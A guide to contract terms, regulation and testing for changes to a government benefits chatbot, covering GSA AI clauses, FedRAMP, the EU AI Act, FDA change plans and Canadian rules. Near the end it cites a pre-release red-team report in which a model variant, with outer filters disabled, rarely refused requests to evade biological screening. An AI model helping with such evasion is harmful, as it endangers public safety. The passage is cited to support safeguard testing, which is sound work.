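Some changes can't wait 30 days. If someone finds a way to make the assistant reveal residents' details, the agency will want the flaw fixed that afternoon. The June draft therefore had a separate rule for emergency and unplanned changes. Letson and colleagues describe the deadline as immediate, while *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) gives it as "as soon as practicable". Either way, the contractor acts first and the agency reviews the change afterwards. An agency can limit that freedom by having emergency changes expire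 after a week unless it approves them.

### Notice without consent

Under these terms, the contractor has to inform the government of a change but doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the benefits agency objects on the tenth day of a 30-day notice period, the integrator may still go ahead on the thirtieth, so the agency has no change authority as this report uses the term.

The government's main remedy is to stop using the system. The March draft let it suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, and the adopted clause lets it suspend use at any time, Will reports. That gives an agency some leverage, because no contractor wants its product switched off. But the benefits agency would have to close the assistant to residents to avoid a change it never agreed to, and the developer would probably release the new version anyway.

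Another part of the March draft allowed the two sides to supplement the change terms in an individual order. An agency could have used this to get a veto by adding that no new version would go live without its written acceptance. The June draft had no equivalent, according to Pullin and colleagues, and left any adjustment to the contracting officer's written authorisation.

Vendors can reasonably object to giving an agency a veto over every change, because a developer that serves thousands of customers from the same machines can't hold back a security fix until one agency replies. That objection doesn't apply to the parts that the integrator controls for one customer, such as the choice of model version, the system prompt, the tools and the search settings. An agency should insist on approving changes to those parts, and accept notice where a shared service makes approval impractical.

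### Whether a prompt edit is "material"

The March draft does not define "material", although its notice terms depend on the word. Suppose the integrator adds a line to the benefits assistant's system prompt telling it to keep answers under 80 words. The edit looks like a formatting change, but the assistant starts leaving out the exceptions to the income limit.

The March version of the seven-day rule covered any change to the service that materially reduced the performance or truthfulness of the answers. The one-line edit about length would probably have qualified because of its effect, however small it looked. The adopted clause, as Will quotes it, requires the contractor to report any "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other listed effects. An integrator could now argue that the edit was not a material change, even if it did real damage.

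Advance notice is harder to apply to the edit, because the integrator would have to recognise beforehand that it mattered. The examples Letson and colleagues list from the June draft include replacing or materially changing a model, but not editing a prompt. However, the same draft named system prompts among the ways a contractor might embed political judgments in a model. GSA evidently understood that a prompt can change a model's answers, and an agency could cite that passage to argue that an edit was material.

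The contract can require the integrator to log every prompt edit where the agency can see it, and to give formal notice of any edit that changes what the assistant tells residents about the rules. If the contract required formal notice of every edit, the integrator might object that it edits the prompt every week, and that notices about punctuation would make the important changes easy to miss.

The seven-day rule doesn't cover edits the government makes itself. If a manager in the programme office tells the assistant not to discuss appeals, the agency needs its own rules to ensure that the change is disclosed.

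### Changes the prime contractor can't see

An integrator can report its own changes, but it may not know about the developer's, such as an update to the safety classifiers around a pinned model. If such an update weakened the benefits assistant, the integrator might never identify it, so the seven-day period would never start.

The March draft dealt with this by making the prime contractor responsible for every service provider's compliance. It also required service providers to send some notices themselves, but the clause alone could not bind them because it defined them as companies that are not parties to the contract.

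Industry objected that GSA was making contractors answer for companies they don't control. Most contractors integrate or use other companies' models and cannot force a commercial developer to change its standard terms or reveal information, according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose developer refused to cooperate. Contractors do lack this leverage, but the agency usually has no contract with the developer, so a broad safe harbour would leave nobody responsible for the developer's changes.

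The June draft was meant to cover the whole supply chain, with companion clauses for the developer, system operator, integrator and service provider. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the integrator's role as including system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails. The draft required the prime contractor to pass the relevant terms down or obtain written confirmation that the other companies had met them, and to report any breach it knew of within 72 hours.

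GSA dropped the four roles from the adopted clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the terms now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model, and a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a developer can't access the accounts where its model runs, so it may never handle that data. The clause could therefore exclude the company that trains every new version of the model.

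Nvidia had argued for something close to this. Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is sensible for privacy but poor for change control, because the developer knows best what has changed in the model.

The delay can also grow if one company is slow to tell another. If the developer found the weakened guardrails on 20 March but told the integrator only on 3 April, the integrator's notice would be due on 10 April, after 40 days of use. To prevent this, the integrator's own contract with the developer or cloud operator should require prompt notice. If neither company will agree, the integrator can at least watch the developer's public change log and test the service itself.

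GSA recognised the danger of silent changes, but in the narrower context of foreign ownership or control. Crowell & Moring report that in June it asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with such cases, where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". A domestic developer free of foreign influence could cause the same problem.

### Time with the successor

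Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old one still runs. This overlap period is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. During it, an agency can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers.

Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The March draft also doesn't define a major version, so how long the agency gets may depend on how the developer numbers its versions. A minor version can still change how an assistant explains a benefit rule, so the benefits agency would do better to ask for 30 days in every case.

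The adopted clause is looser when an outside company retires the model. The contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. For example, Zava reports that Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire an older Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor covered by the clause could have waited until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving it 54 days. That is enough time to test the replacement if it is available and the agency already has its test questions ready.

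OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down on the same November day. An agency that relied on it to test a successor model would have had to replace its tests and its model at the same time.

The evaluation period doesn't oblige anyone to keep the old model if the new one fails testing, so the contract should let the agency choose another model or end the contract without penalty. Otherwise, the agency could find that the new model is worse and still have to use it.

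### Owning the prompt and the fine-tune

Both drafts gave the government ownership of its prompts, documents and fine-tunes. The March draft also reserved fine-tuned models for the government's exclusive use. It counted configurations made specifically for the government as "custom developments", so the benefits agency would probably also own the integrator's additions to the system prompt.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement feared that contractors would lose their general methods for writing prompts or building search systems once the results appeared in an answer. GSA responded in the adopted clause by protecting material that contractors developed independently of the contract. That seems fair, because the agency needs the exact text of its own prompt but doesn't need to own the techniques that an integrator uses for all its clients.

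Ownership is less useful if the agency doesn't hold a copy. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom developments unless the government directs otherwise in writing. According to Zava, the adopted text names "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Embeddings are lists of numbers that let software search documents by meaning. Deletion stops a former contractor from keeping residents' information, but it could destroy the only copy of earlier prompts and the fine-tuned model the agency paid for.

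The March draft gave agencies a right to export their data. Its examples of that data included conversation histories and knowledge bases but not fine-tuned weights. Even if the benefits agency obtained those weights, it might not be able to use them without a base model that the developer still owns and may refuse to supply.

### Secret weights and secret tests

Under the June draft, contractors would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. Developers have good reason to want this, because a competitor that obtained the weights could run the model without paying for its training. The agency loses little, since it couldn't predict the model's answers from the weights.

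An agency needs to know whether the weights have changed. Without disclosing them, the contractor can supply a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file that changes if any part of the file changes. The exception for trade secrets is a harder problem, because a company could claim that it covers the company's own system prompt or filter rules, which can change an answer as easily as the weights can. The contract should name the parts that the agency is entitled to see.

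GSA reserved the right to run automated tests at any time on the system as configured for government users, and in the drafts it did not have to show the contractor the questions. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them well without improving it elsewhere. But contractors can't easily fix a failure without an explanation. The June draft partly addressed that objection by requiring the government to disclose the basis for a finding of bias if it intended to act on the finding.

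For the weakened benefits assistant, this right could matter more than the seven-day notice. If the agency ran the same private questions every day, it might notice the change on 2 March, 25 days before the integrator's deadline. It would need to test the live assistant, because testing the model alone would miss a fault in the prompt or the filters. The clause permits these tests, but the agency has to write the questions and find someone to read the results.

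### "Unbiased AI" and pressure on the model

Governments can also use contracts to press for changes in a model's behaviour. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The concern behind it is similar to the one about silent changes, that a developer could build a political slant into a model and tell nobody. The order allows vendors to show neutrality by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

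The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these ideas into purchasing rules. Its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI in general, M-25-22, asks agencies to include contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, sets disclosure rules for language models.

Under M-26-04, agencies must get basic documents, including the vendor's usage policy and a model or system card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the product. An agency that needs more can request further information, including details of system prompts and of what a reseller or integrator has added to the original model. The benefits agency would want this further information and a contract term requiring the vendor to update it, because the system prompt may have changed six months after the contract is signed.

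In its March draft, GSA asked for "commercial efforts" to keep models truthful and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June it dropped that example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, a stricter standard. It also extended the rule to fine-tunes, retrieval sources and system prompts. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the principles, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

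The adopted clause is much milder. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must ensure that it acknowledges uncertainty. Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat from a requirement she considered technically and contractually unworkable.

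The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, warned that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though he thought the final text left less room for it.

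An official who dislikes how the benefits assistant explains work requirements for food assistance could call it ideological and suspend the assistant until the integrator rewrote the explanation. Under the June draft, a contractor that got written notice of a breach of the principles had a chance to fix it before the government ended the contract and charged the contractor for removing the system. That protected contractors from sudden penalties, but it also gave them a strong reason to change the model's answers as the official wished. The adopted clause caps the removal costs at 25% of the affected order, Will reports, but a charge of that size is still enough to pressure a contractor to comply.

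An even broader clause in the March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to implement, on request, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A new directive could have changed how a model behaved without a new negotiation.

A government sometimes has to demand a change, for instance when an assistant misstates the law. The demand should be approved and recorded like any other change. If an official can get an answer altered by phoning the vendor, residents have no way to learn who made the decision.

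### The European alternative

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, revised in March 2025, are meant to help public bodies apply the EU's AI Act. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission wrote them. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as many of those used to decide on benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. Buyers choose whether to attach the clauses to a contract.

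The full version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, enable logging and human oversight, and submit to audits. These duties give a buyer more grounds for questioning a change than a seven-day notice does. An auditor can ask how the supplier assessed the risks of the change and compare the answer with the documentation.

The European clauses leave intellectual property, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A buyer that used them would still have to settle who owns a fine-tuned model and who must accept a new version before it goes live. GSA's text covers ownership in detail and sets fixed notice and testing periods that an agency can enforce, but it is weaker on the supplier's process for managing risk. The benefits agency could sensibly take its audit and documentation terms from the European clauses and its notice and testing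 periods from GSA.

### A buyer's checklist

The time limits below are suggestions, and an agency may have to pay more for some of these terms.

- **Approval:** The integrator gets written approval before it changes the model version, system prompt, tools or search settings. Silence does not count as approval.
- **Planned changes:** The agency gets 30 days' notice of other planned changes. A change is material if it alters the answers to the agency's own test questions in a way that matters to residents.
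- **Harmful changes:** Notice is due 48 hours after any company in the chain identifies the harm, and the integrator rolls the change back on request if it can. In the example above, notice would come by 22 March, and only better testing could shorten the 19 days of use before the fault was found.
- **Emergencies:** The contractor may act at once but must report the change the same day. The change expires after seven days unless the agency approves it.
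- **Upstream notices:** The integrator forwards every retirement or change notice within one business day, to a shared agency mailbox that several people read.
- **New versions:** The old and new models run side by side for at least 30 days, whatever the version number. If the new one fails, the agency can choose another or leave without penalty.
- **Copies:** The agency receives each version of its prompts and documents as it goes live, and any fine-tuned weights that the licence allows. The contractor deletes nothing at the end until the agency confirms that its copies work.
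- **Disclosure:** The contract lists the parts of the configuration that the agency may inspect. For weights it can't see, it gets a hash, or at least a signed statement of the version in use.
- **Testing:** The agency may test the live service with private questions as often as it likes, and usage limits do not block the tests.
- **Official requests:** Anyone in government who wants the model to behave differently asks in writing, and the request goes into the change record with that person's name.

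## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

A contract can give the benefits agency the right to approve changes, but the agency must still decide which ones to review. Suppose the assistant has 50 changes in a month, mostly corrected web pages, with some prompt edits, software patches and filter adjustments. A panel that spent half a day on each would need 25 working days, more than a month has. Security fixes would be delayed, and residents would keep getting a wrong income limit while the correction waited for approval.

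If an agency approves a system only once, problems build up gradually because each later edit looks too small to need fresh approval. After a year, the assistant may have a different model, a prompt twice as long and a new source of documents, while the approval still describes the system that the agency tested at launch.

American, European and Canadian authorities have each set rules for which changes need review. Few of these rules would bind a state benefits assistant, but an agency can borrow from them when writing its own.

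### Notice in place of permission

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Its older process required providers to ask permission before making a significant change to their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced an alternative in which providers only have to notify their government customers. FedRAMP reasoned that the permission rule had pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products, and that agencies were waiting too long for new features.

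FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 24 June 2026. Providers must follow them from 1 January 2027 to keep a certification, but services on the older "Rev5" route have a grace period until 1 June. The provider decides which type a significant change is.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and fixes | None |
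| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on federal customers' data | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing verification |
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another security class | New assessment required |

A provider must keep records of how it classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice must explain the classification and name the person who approved the change. In an emergency, the provider can make a change before supplying the paperwork. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

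Treating an added model as a modest change makes sense for security, because the data stays inside a service the government has already approved. Adding a model to a menu also changes no answers until somebody selects it. But suppose a provider classified a replacement as a modest change too, and put a new model behind the benefits assistant on Monday 7 December. Notice would not be due until 21 December, and at 500 conversations a day the assistant would have held 7,000 by then.

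### Changed systems and changed models in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for changes to high-risk systems and changes to general-purpose models. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes over the provider's legal duties.

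The provider usually judges first whether a change is substantial, and national regulators can disagree. The EU AI Act, as passed, set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. An agency should therefore check which date is in force.

A European version of the benefits assistant might not be high-risk if it only explained the benefits rules. If the agency started using it to assess applications, its purpose would change and the high-risk rules would probably apply, even if the model stayed the same.

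Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another developer's model may become the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications are that large.

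A company that fine-tunes a model often doesn't know how much computing power the developer used to train it. If it can't estimate the figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The lower figure is based on 10^23 because the European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than that many operations.

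The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that anything the developer does to build on the same large training run, including later fine-tuning, counts as work on the same model. Another company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own modification. This is a sensible way to decide who must write the model's documentation, but it gives a public body no warning when the developer changes the model's behaviour.

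### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that rarely change better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a device together with a set of future changes, which are described in a predetermined change control plan.

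The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), updated in August 2025, describes what a plan for changing an AI device should contain. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version for each one, with the pass marks fixed in advance. It also assesses the risks and benefits. After the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer decides whether a particular change fits it. If so, the manufacturer can release the change and keep a record. If not, it will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction.

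The guidance describes an invented hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. A retrained model that passes this test can go straight into use. In another version, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no test for it, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

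A planned change also needs a new authorisation if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol in carrying it out. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new authorisation.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Most of that period came before the final guidance, so the current share may be higher. The researchers suspect there are unidentified barriers. One may be that a manufacturer must know in advance what it will want to change and how it will test the result. The benefits agency could easily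 do that for corrections to benefit rates, but hardly at all for a base model that doesn't exist yet.

The FDA's examples are mostly about retraining, but generative AI has more parts that can change. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that such a device can change through its prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails as well as its model. The options for handling a change range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release.

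Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. The FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect updates that another company makes to that model. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA's discussion paper sets no policy. For now, a manufacturer that edits a medical chatbot's prompt has to apply the general test of safety and effectiveness.

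### A new assessment when the system's job changes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, including decisions on benefits. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured review of the system's risks. Under the directive's 2023 text, the official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

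The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. The directive requires no special approval to operate a system at levels I and II. The deputy head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. A change that raises a system's level can therefore require approval from someone more senior.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, gives examples of when a department needs a new assessment, such as when it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and moving a system unchanged to a cloud host don't require one. Retraining needs a new assessment only if it significantly affects what the system can do.

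This approach is the closest of the four to what the benefits agency needs, because it depends on what the system does. But the department can't tell whether retraining was significant until it has tested the result, and the guide doesn't specify a test. The exemption for a change of host also assumes that everything else stays the same, including the default filters.

The guide excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites but covers one that officers use to recommend a course of action. A Canadian benefits chatbot would probably be exempt as long as it only pointed residents to official pages. If caseworkers began asking it which applications to approve, the directive would apply, even if nobody had changed the chatbot's configuration.

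### The same edits under different rules

The table applies these rules to three changes. Each row concerns a system that its rules cover, so the FDA row is about a medical chatbot. The results are interpretations, since FedRAMP's rules and the Canadian guide don't mention prompts.

| Rules | New instruction in the system prompt | Corrected page in the corpus | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Probably routine, so no notice; not covered if the agency makes the edit | Not covered if the page belongs to the agency | Probably adaptive, so notice comes afterwards |
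| EU, high-risk systems | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Unlikely to count | Same test as for the prompt |
| EU, modified models | No training, so the compute threshold is irrelevant | No training, so the compute threshold is irrelevant | The model's developer keeps the duties |
| FDA | New authorisation if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no plan covers it | Usually an internal record | Same test as for the prompt |
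| Canada | Updated assessment if it changes functionality or scope | Probably maintenance | Updated assessment if it changes functionality or scope |

FedRAMP's categories suit ordinary software, where a big engineering project usually carries more risk than a small fix, but they fit AI systems less well. The tests for a transformative change include extensive design work, a separate budget and major updates to security documents. A prompt instruction not to discuss appeals takes seconds to add and meets none of these tests, but it would leave every resident who asks how to challenge a decision without help. A new model version might reword thousands of answers and still give those residents the right advice.

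The same thing can happen by accident, as it did with the length limit in Claude Code. The size of an edit is weak evidence of its effect. Most new base models deserve a careful look and most prompt edits are harmless, but an agency that exempts small edits will miss some of the worst ones.

Computing power is an even poorer guide. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 50,000 old agency letters of 500 words each, and goes through them three times. The model would read about 100 million tokens, or word fragments. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

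6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

The fine-tune takes less than 1/500 of the computation set by even the lower European threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, yet it could teach the assistant outdated rules. A developer could also use far more computation to make its model better at programming without changing any answers about food assistance. The Commission chose its threshold to decide who counts as a provider, and an agency shouldn't use it to decide what to test.

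### Tiers for the benefits assistant

The scheme below is this reference's own, and its deadlines are suggestions. It sorts changes by what they could do to residents. For each proposed change, the agency's platform team works through these questions and stops at the first "yes":

1. Will the assistant do a new job, serve a new kind of user or use new personal data? If so, the change is in tier 4.
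2. Does the change replace or retrain the model, or tell the assistant to stop answering on some subject? If so, it is in tier 3.
3. Does it only bring a fact into line with an official source? If so, it is in tier 1.

Everything else goes into tier 2. The integrator can suggest a tier, but the agency decides, because a company that wants to release a change has a reason to call it minor.

| Change | Tier | Approver | Required tests | Deadline |
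|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected benefit rate in the corpus | 1 | Rules specialist in the programme office | Comparison with the official rate table, then five questions to the live assistant | Live within one business day |
| Rewritten page on who counts as part of a household | 2 | The assistant's manager at the agency | All test questions about households, before and after | Decision within three business days |
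| Prompt line limiting answers to 80 words | 2 | The assistant's manager at the agency | Full set of test questions, including those whose answers contain exceptions | Decision within three business days |
| New instruction not to discuss appeals | 3 | Head of the programme office, after legal advice | Full set, plus questions about appeals and hearings in many wordings | Decision within ten business days |
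| New base model | 3 | Head of the programme office, after advice from the platform team | Full set on the old and new models, plus checks of filters and tools | Decision by day 20 of a 30-day overlap |
| Recommending decisions to caseworkers | 4 | Head of the agency | New impact assessment, trial on closed cases and outside review | None; the new use stays off until approval |

The corrected rate goes live fastest because the assistant will keep giving wrong answers until it does. If 40 of its 500 daily conversations involve that rate, it would give 400 more wrong answers during a ten-day review. The five live questions also test the income calculator, because the assistant might quote the new rate from the web page but still calculate with the old one.

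Tier 1 works like a small version of an FDA plan. The agency approves a kind of change once, sets a check that each change of that kind must pass, and lets a specialist make those changes. The approval covers nothing else, so if a specialist correcting a rate also rewrites the paragraph on who may claim it, the edit moves to tier 2.

Test results can also move a change to a stricter tier. The 80-word limit starts in tier 2 because it looks like a style change. If tests show that it makes the assistant leave out exceptions, the assistant's manager can reject the edit or send it to the head of the programme office, but can't approve it alone. The FDA's hospital monitor went back for review for a similar reason, after retraining gave it an ability that nobody had planned.

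A senior approver and a lawyer must review any instruction to avoid a subject, because the people it affects may never learn what they missed. Such an instruction can be justified. If the assistant is giving residents the wrong deadline for appeals, for example, the agency should stop it from answering those questions that afternoon and send them to the phone line. The platform team's duty manager can make this kind of emergency change, or an urgent security fix, without waiting for the usual approver. As with a contractor's emergency changes, the change should lapse after seven days unless it is approved, and the team should run the tests it skipped in the meantime.

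An agency may have little time to approve a new base model, because the old one may soon be withdrawn. If the agency decides by day 20, it has ten days to try another model should the replacement fail. If no model passes in time, the agency should close the assistant and give residents the phone number.

In tiers 2 and 3, the agency should compare the results with those of the system it originally approved, as well as those of the previous version. Suppose the approved assistant answered 95% of the test questions correctly, and the agency tolerates a loss of two percentage points. If the agency compared each version only with the one before, five edits that each lowered the score by one point would all pass, leaving the assistant at 90%. Measured against the original 95%, the third edit would fail. In the FDA's monitor example, every retrained model is likewise compared with the original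 device.

Even a good sorting scheme only works when somebody proposes a change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's quality rules require fresh verification after a design change, but that a generative system's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. The benefits assistant could become less accurate this way because income limits for food assistance normally change every October. If nobody updates the pages and the calculator, the assistant will start giving wrong answers on October 1, even though its configuration is still the one the agency approved. The agency should therefore run the full set of test questions every October, with the new limits in the answer key, even if the change log is empty.

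## Testing a new version before it replaces the old one

When a new base model becomes available, the head of the benefits agency's programme office has 20 days to decide whether residents should get it. The developer's benchmark scores are little help, because they don't cover cases like that of a resident who has just started a part-time job and wants to keep her food assistance. The agency has to find out where the new version behaves differently from the old one, and whether any group of residents would be worse off.

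The steps below are suited to testing a new model, and a shorter version is suited to testing a rewritten prompt. The benefits agency's figures are invented, and the thresholds are suggestions.

### The same questions for both versions

The platform team first records the old model version and saves its prompt, filters and settings. It also copies the web pages and the calculator's thresholds as they stand that day, and both versions work from that copy. If they used the live pages, a specialist who corrected one halfway through the test could make the new model look better than it is.

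The team then runs the old version twice, because a language model may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. If the two runs disagree on, say, 3% of the questions, and the new version also disagrees with the old one on about 3%, the switch has probably made little difference.

Most of the test questions should come from real residents, with names and case numbers removed and spelling mistakes left in. Staff add rare but serious cases, such as a question about appeals from someone whose benefit stopped yesterday. A rules specialist writes down the correct answers in advance, and the people who mark the results don't know which version produced which answer.

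The markers count wrong answers and wrongful refusals, where the assistant declines a question it should have answered. A version that refuses more often will usually give fewer wrong answers, so an agency that counted only wrong answers could judge a less useful assistant to be better. They also look for answers that the assistant should have left to a caseworker.

The integrator can do some of this work. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that contractors can't see inside a developer's model, but accepted that they can document their own prompts, check the retrieval system and sample the answers.

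A new model often needs a new prompt, so the team should test it with the old prompt first and then with the new one. The team should also check the tools, because changing models can silently alter the format of answers and the way a model uses tools, according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's guidance. If the income calculator expects "1800" and the new model sends "$1,800 a month", the calculation may fail even though the model interpreted the question correctly.

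Where the cloud service allows it, the team should also run the questions with the outer filters off, because one safeguard can hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with OpenAI's separate filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although early versions of previous models had refused them. With every production safeguard on, all variants refused, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the change. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in that test.

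### Results by topic and by group

A new model's average test score can improve even if one group of residents gets worse service. The model might explain income limits better to almost everyone but refuse more questions that mention a drug conviction, because those questions resemble requests about drugs. If they make up 1% of the test, the extra refusals will barely affect the overall score.

The team therefore compares error and refusal rates separately for each topic, such as income, household members and appeals, and for each group of residents it can identify. It can test for differences between groups without collecting anyone's personal details by writing pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as the language, the resident's age or a mention of disability, and checking whether the answers differ even though the same rules apply.

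### How many questions are enough

Suppose the old version wrongly refuses 2% of questions and the agency wants to know if the new one refuses 5%. At 500 conversations a day, that rise would mean 25 residents turned away each day instead of 10. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of cases that each version must answer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

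Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the rate the agency wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, which means that two equally good versions would produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise of that size. With less rounding, the first bracket squared is 7.849:

n = 7.849 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585.2

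Rounded up, that is 586 cases per version, or 1,172 answers to mark. At two minutes each, marking takes one person about 39 hours. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 2% to 3%, would take about 3,800 cases per version.

The formula assumes that each version gets a separate set of questions. If both get the same set, the team can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one version refused and the other didn't. If the new version refuses everything the old one did and some more, about 260 questions are enough. If the two versions' refusals are unrelated, the team needs about 586. It can't know beforehand which case is closer, so 586 is a sensible number to plan for.

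Changes are harder to detect in small groups of questions. If 60 of the 586 questions are in Spanish, the test has at best about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a rise in their refusal rate from 2% to 5%. It would reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 16%. Even if the new version refused none of the 60, its true refusal rate for Spanish questions could still be nearly 5%.

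The agency can avoid this problem for Spanish by translating all 586 questions. It is harder to avoid for residents with drug convictions, because the team would learn little more from 586 lightly reworded copies of 20 questions than from the original 20. For a group like that, a specialist should read every answer that changed and judge each one on its merits. Even a single new refusal with no basis in the rules is worth investigating, regardless of the statistical results.

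Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agency tests 20 groups, each at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the new version is no worse. It can retest the flagged group with new questions before rejecting the model.

### From unseen answers to a small release

Next, the new version answers real questions, but residents don't see its answers. Engineers call this shadow running. The software sends each resident's first message to both versions, shows the resident the old version's answer and stores the new version's answer for comparison. Later messages are less useful because the resident is replying to the old version.

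Shadow running supplies 586 cases in less than two days. If a tenth of residents write in Spanish, collecting 586 Spanish cases takes 12 days. The team must disconnect the new version from any tool that takes real actions, such as booking, or a resident might end up with two appointments. If the new model comes from a different company, the agency must also check that its privacy terms allow that company to process residents' questions.

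After approval, a small share of residents get the new version. The software should choose them at random and keep each person on one version throughout. The agency can then learn things it couldn't from the earlier stages, such as whether people give up halfway or phone because the answer confused them. But if 5% of residents get the new version, which amounts to 25 conversations a day, the agency would need 24 days to collect 586 cases, so a short trial can catch only severe faults.

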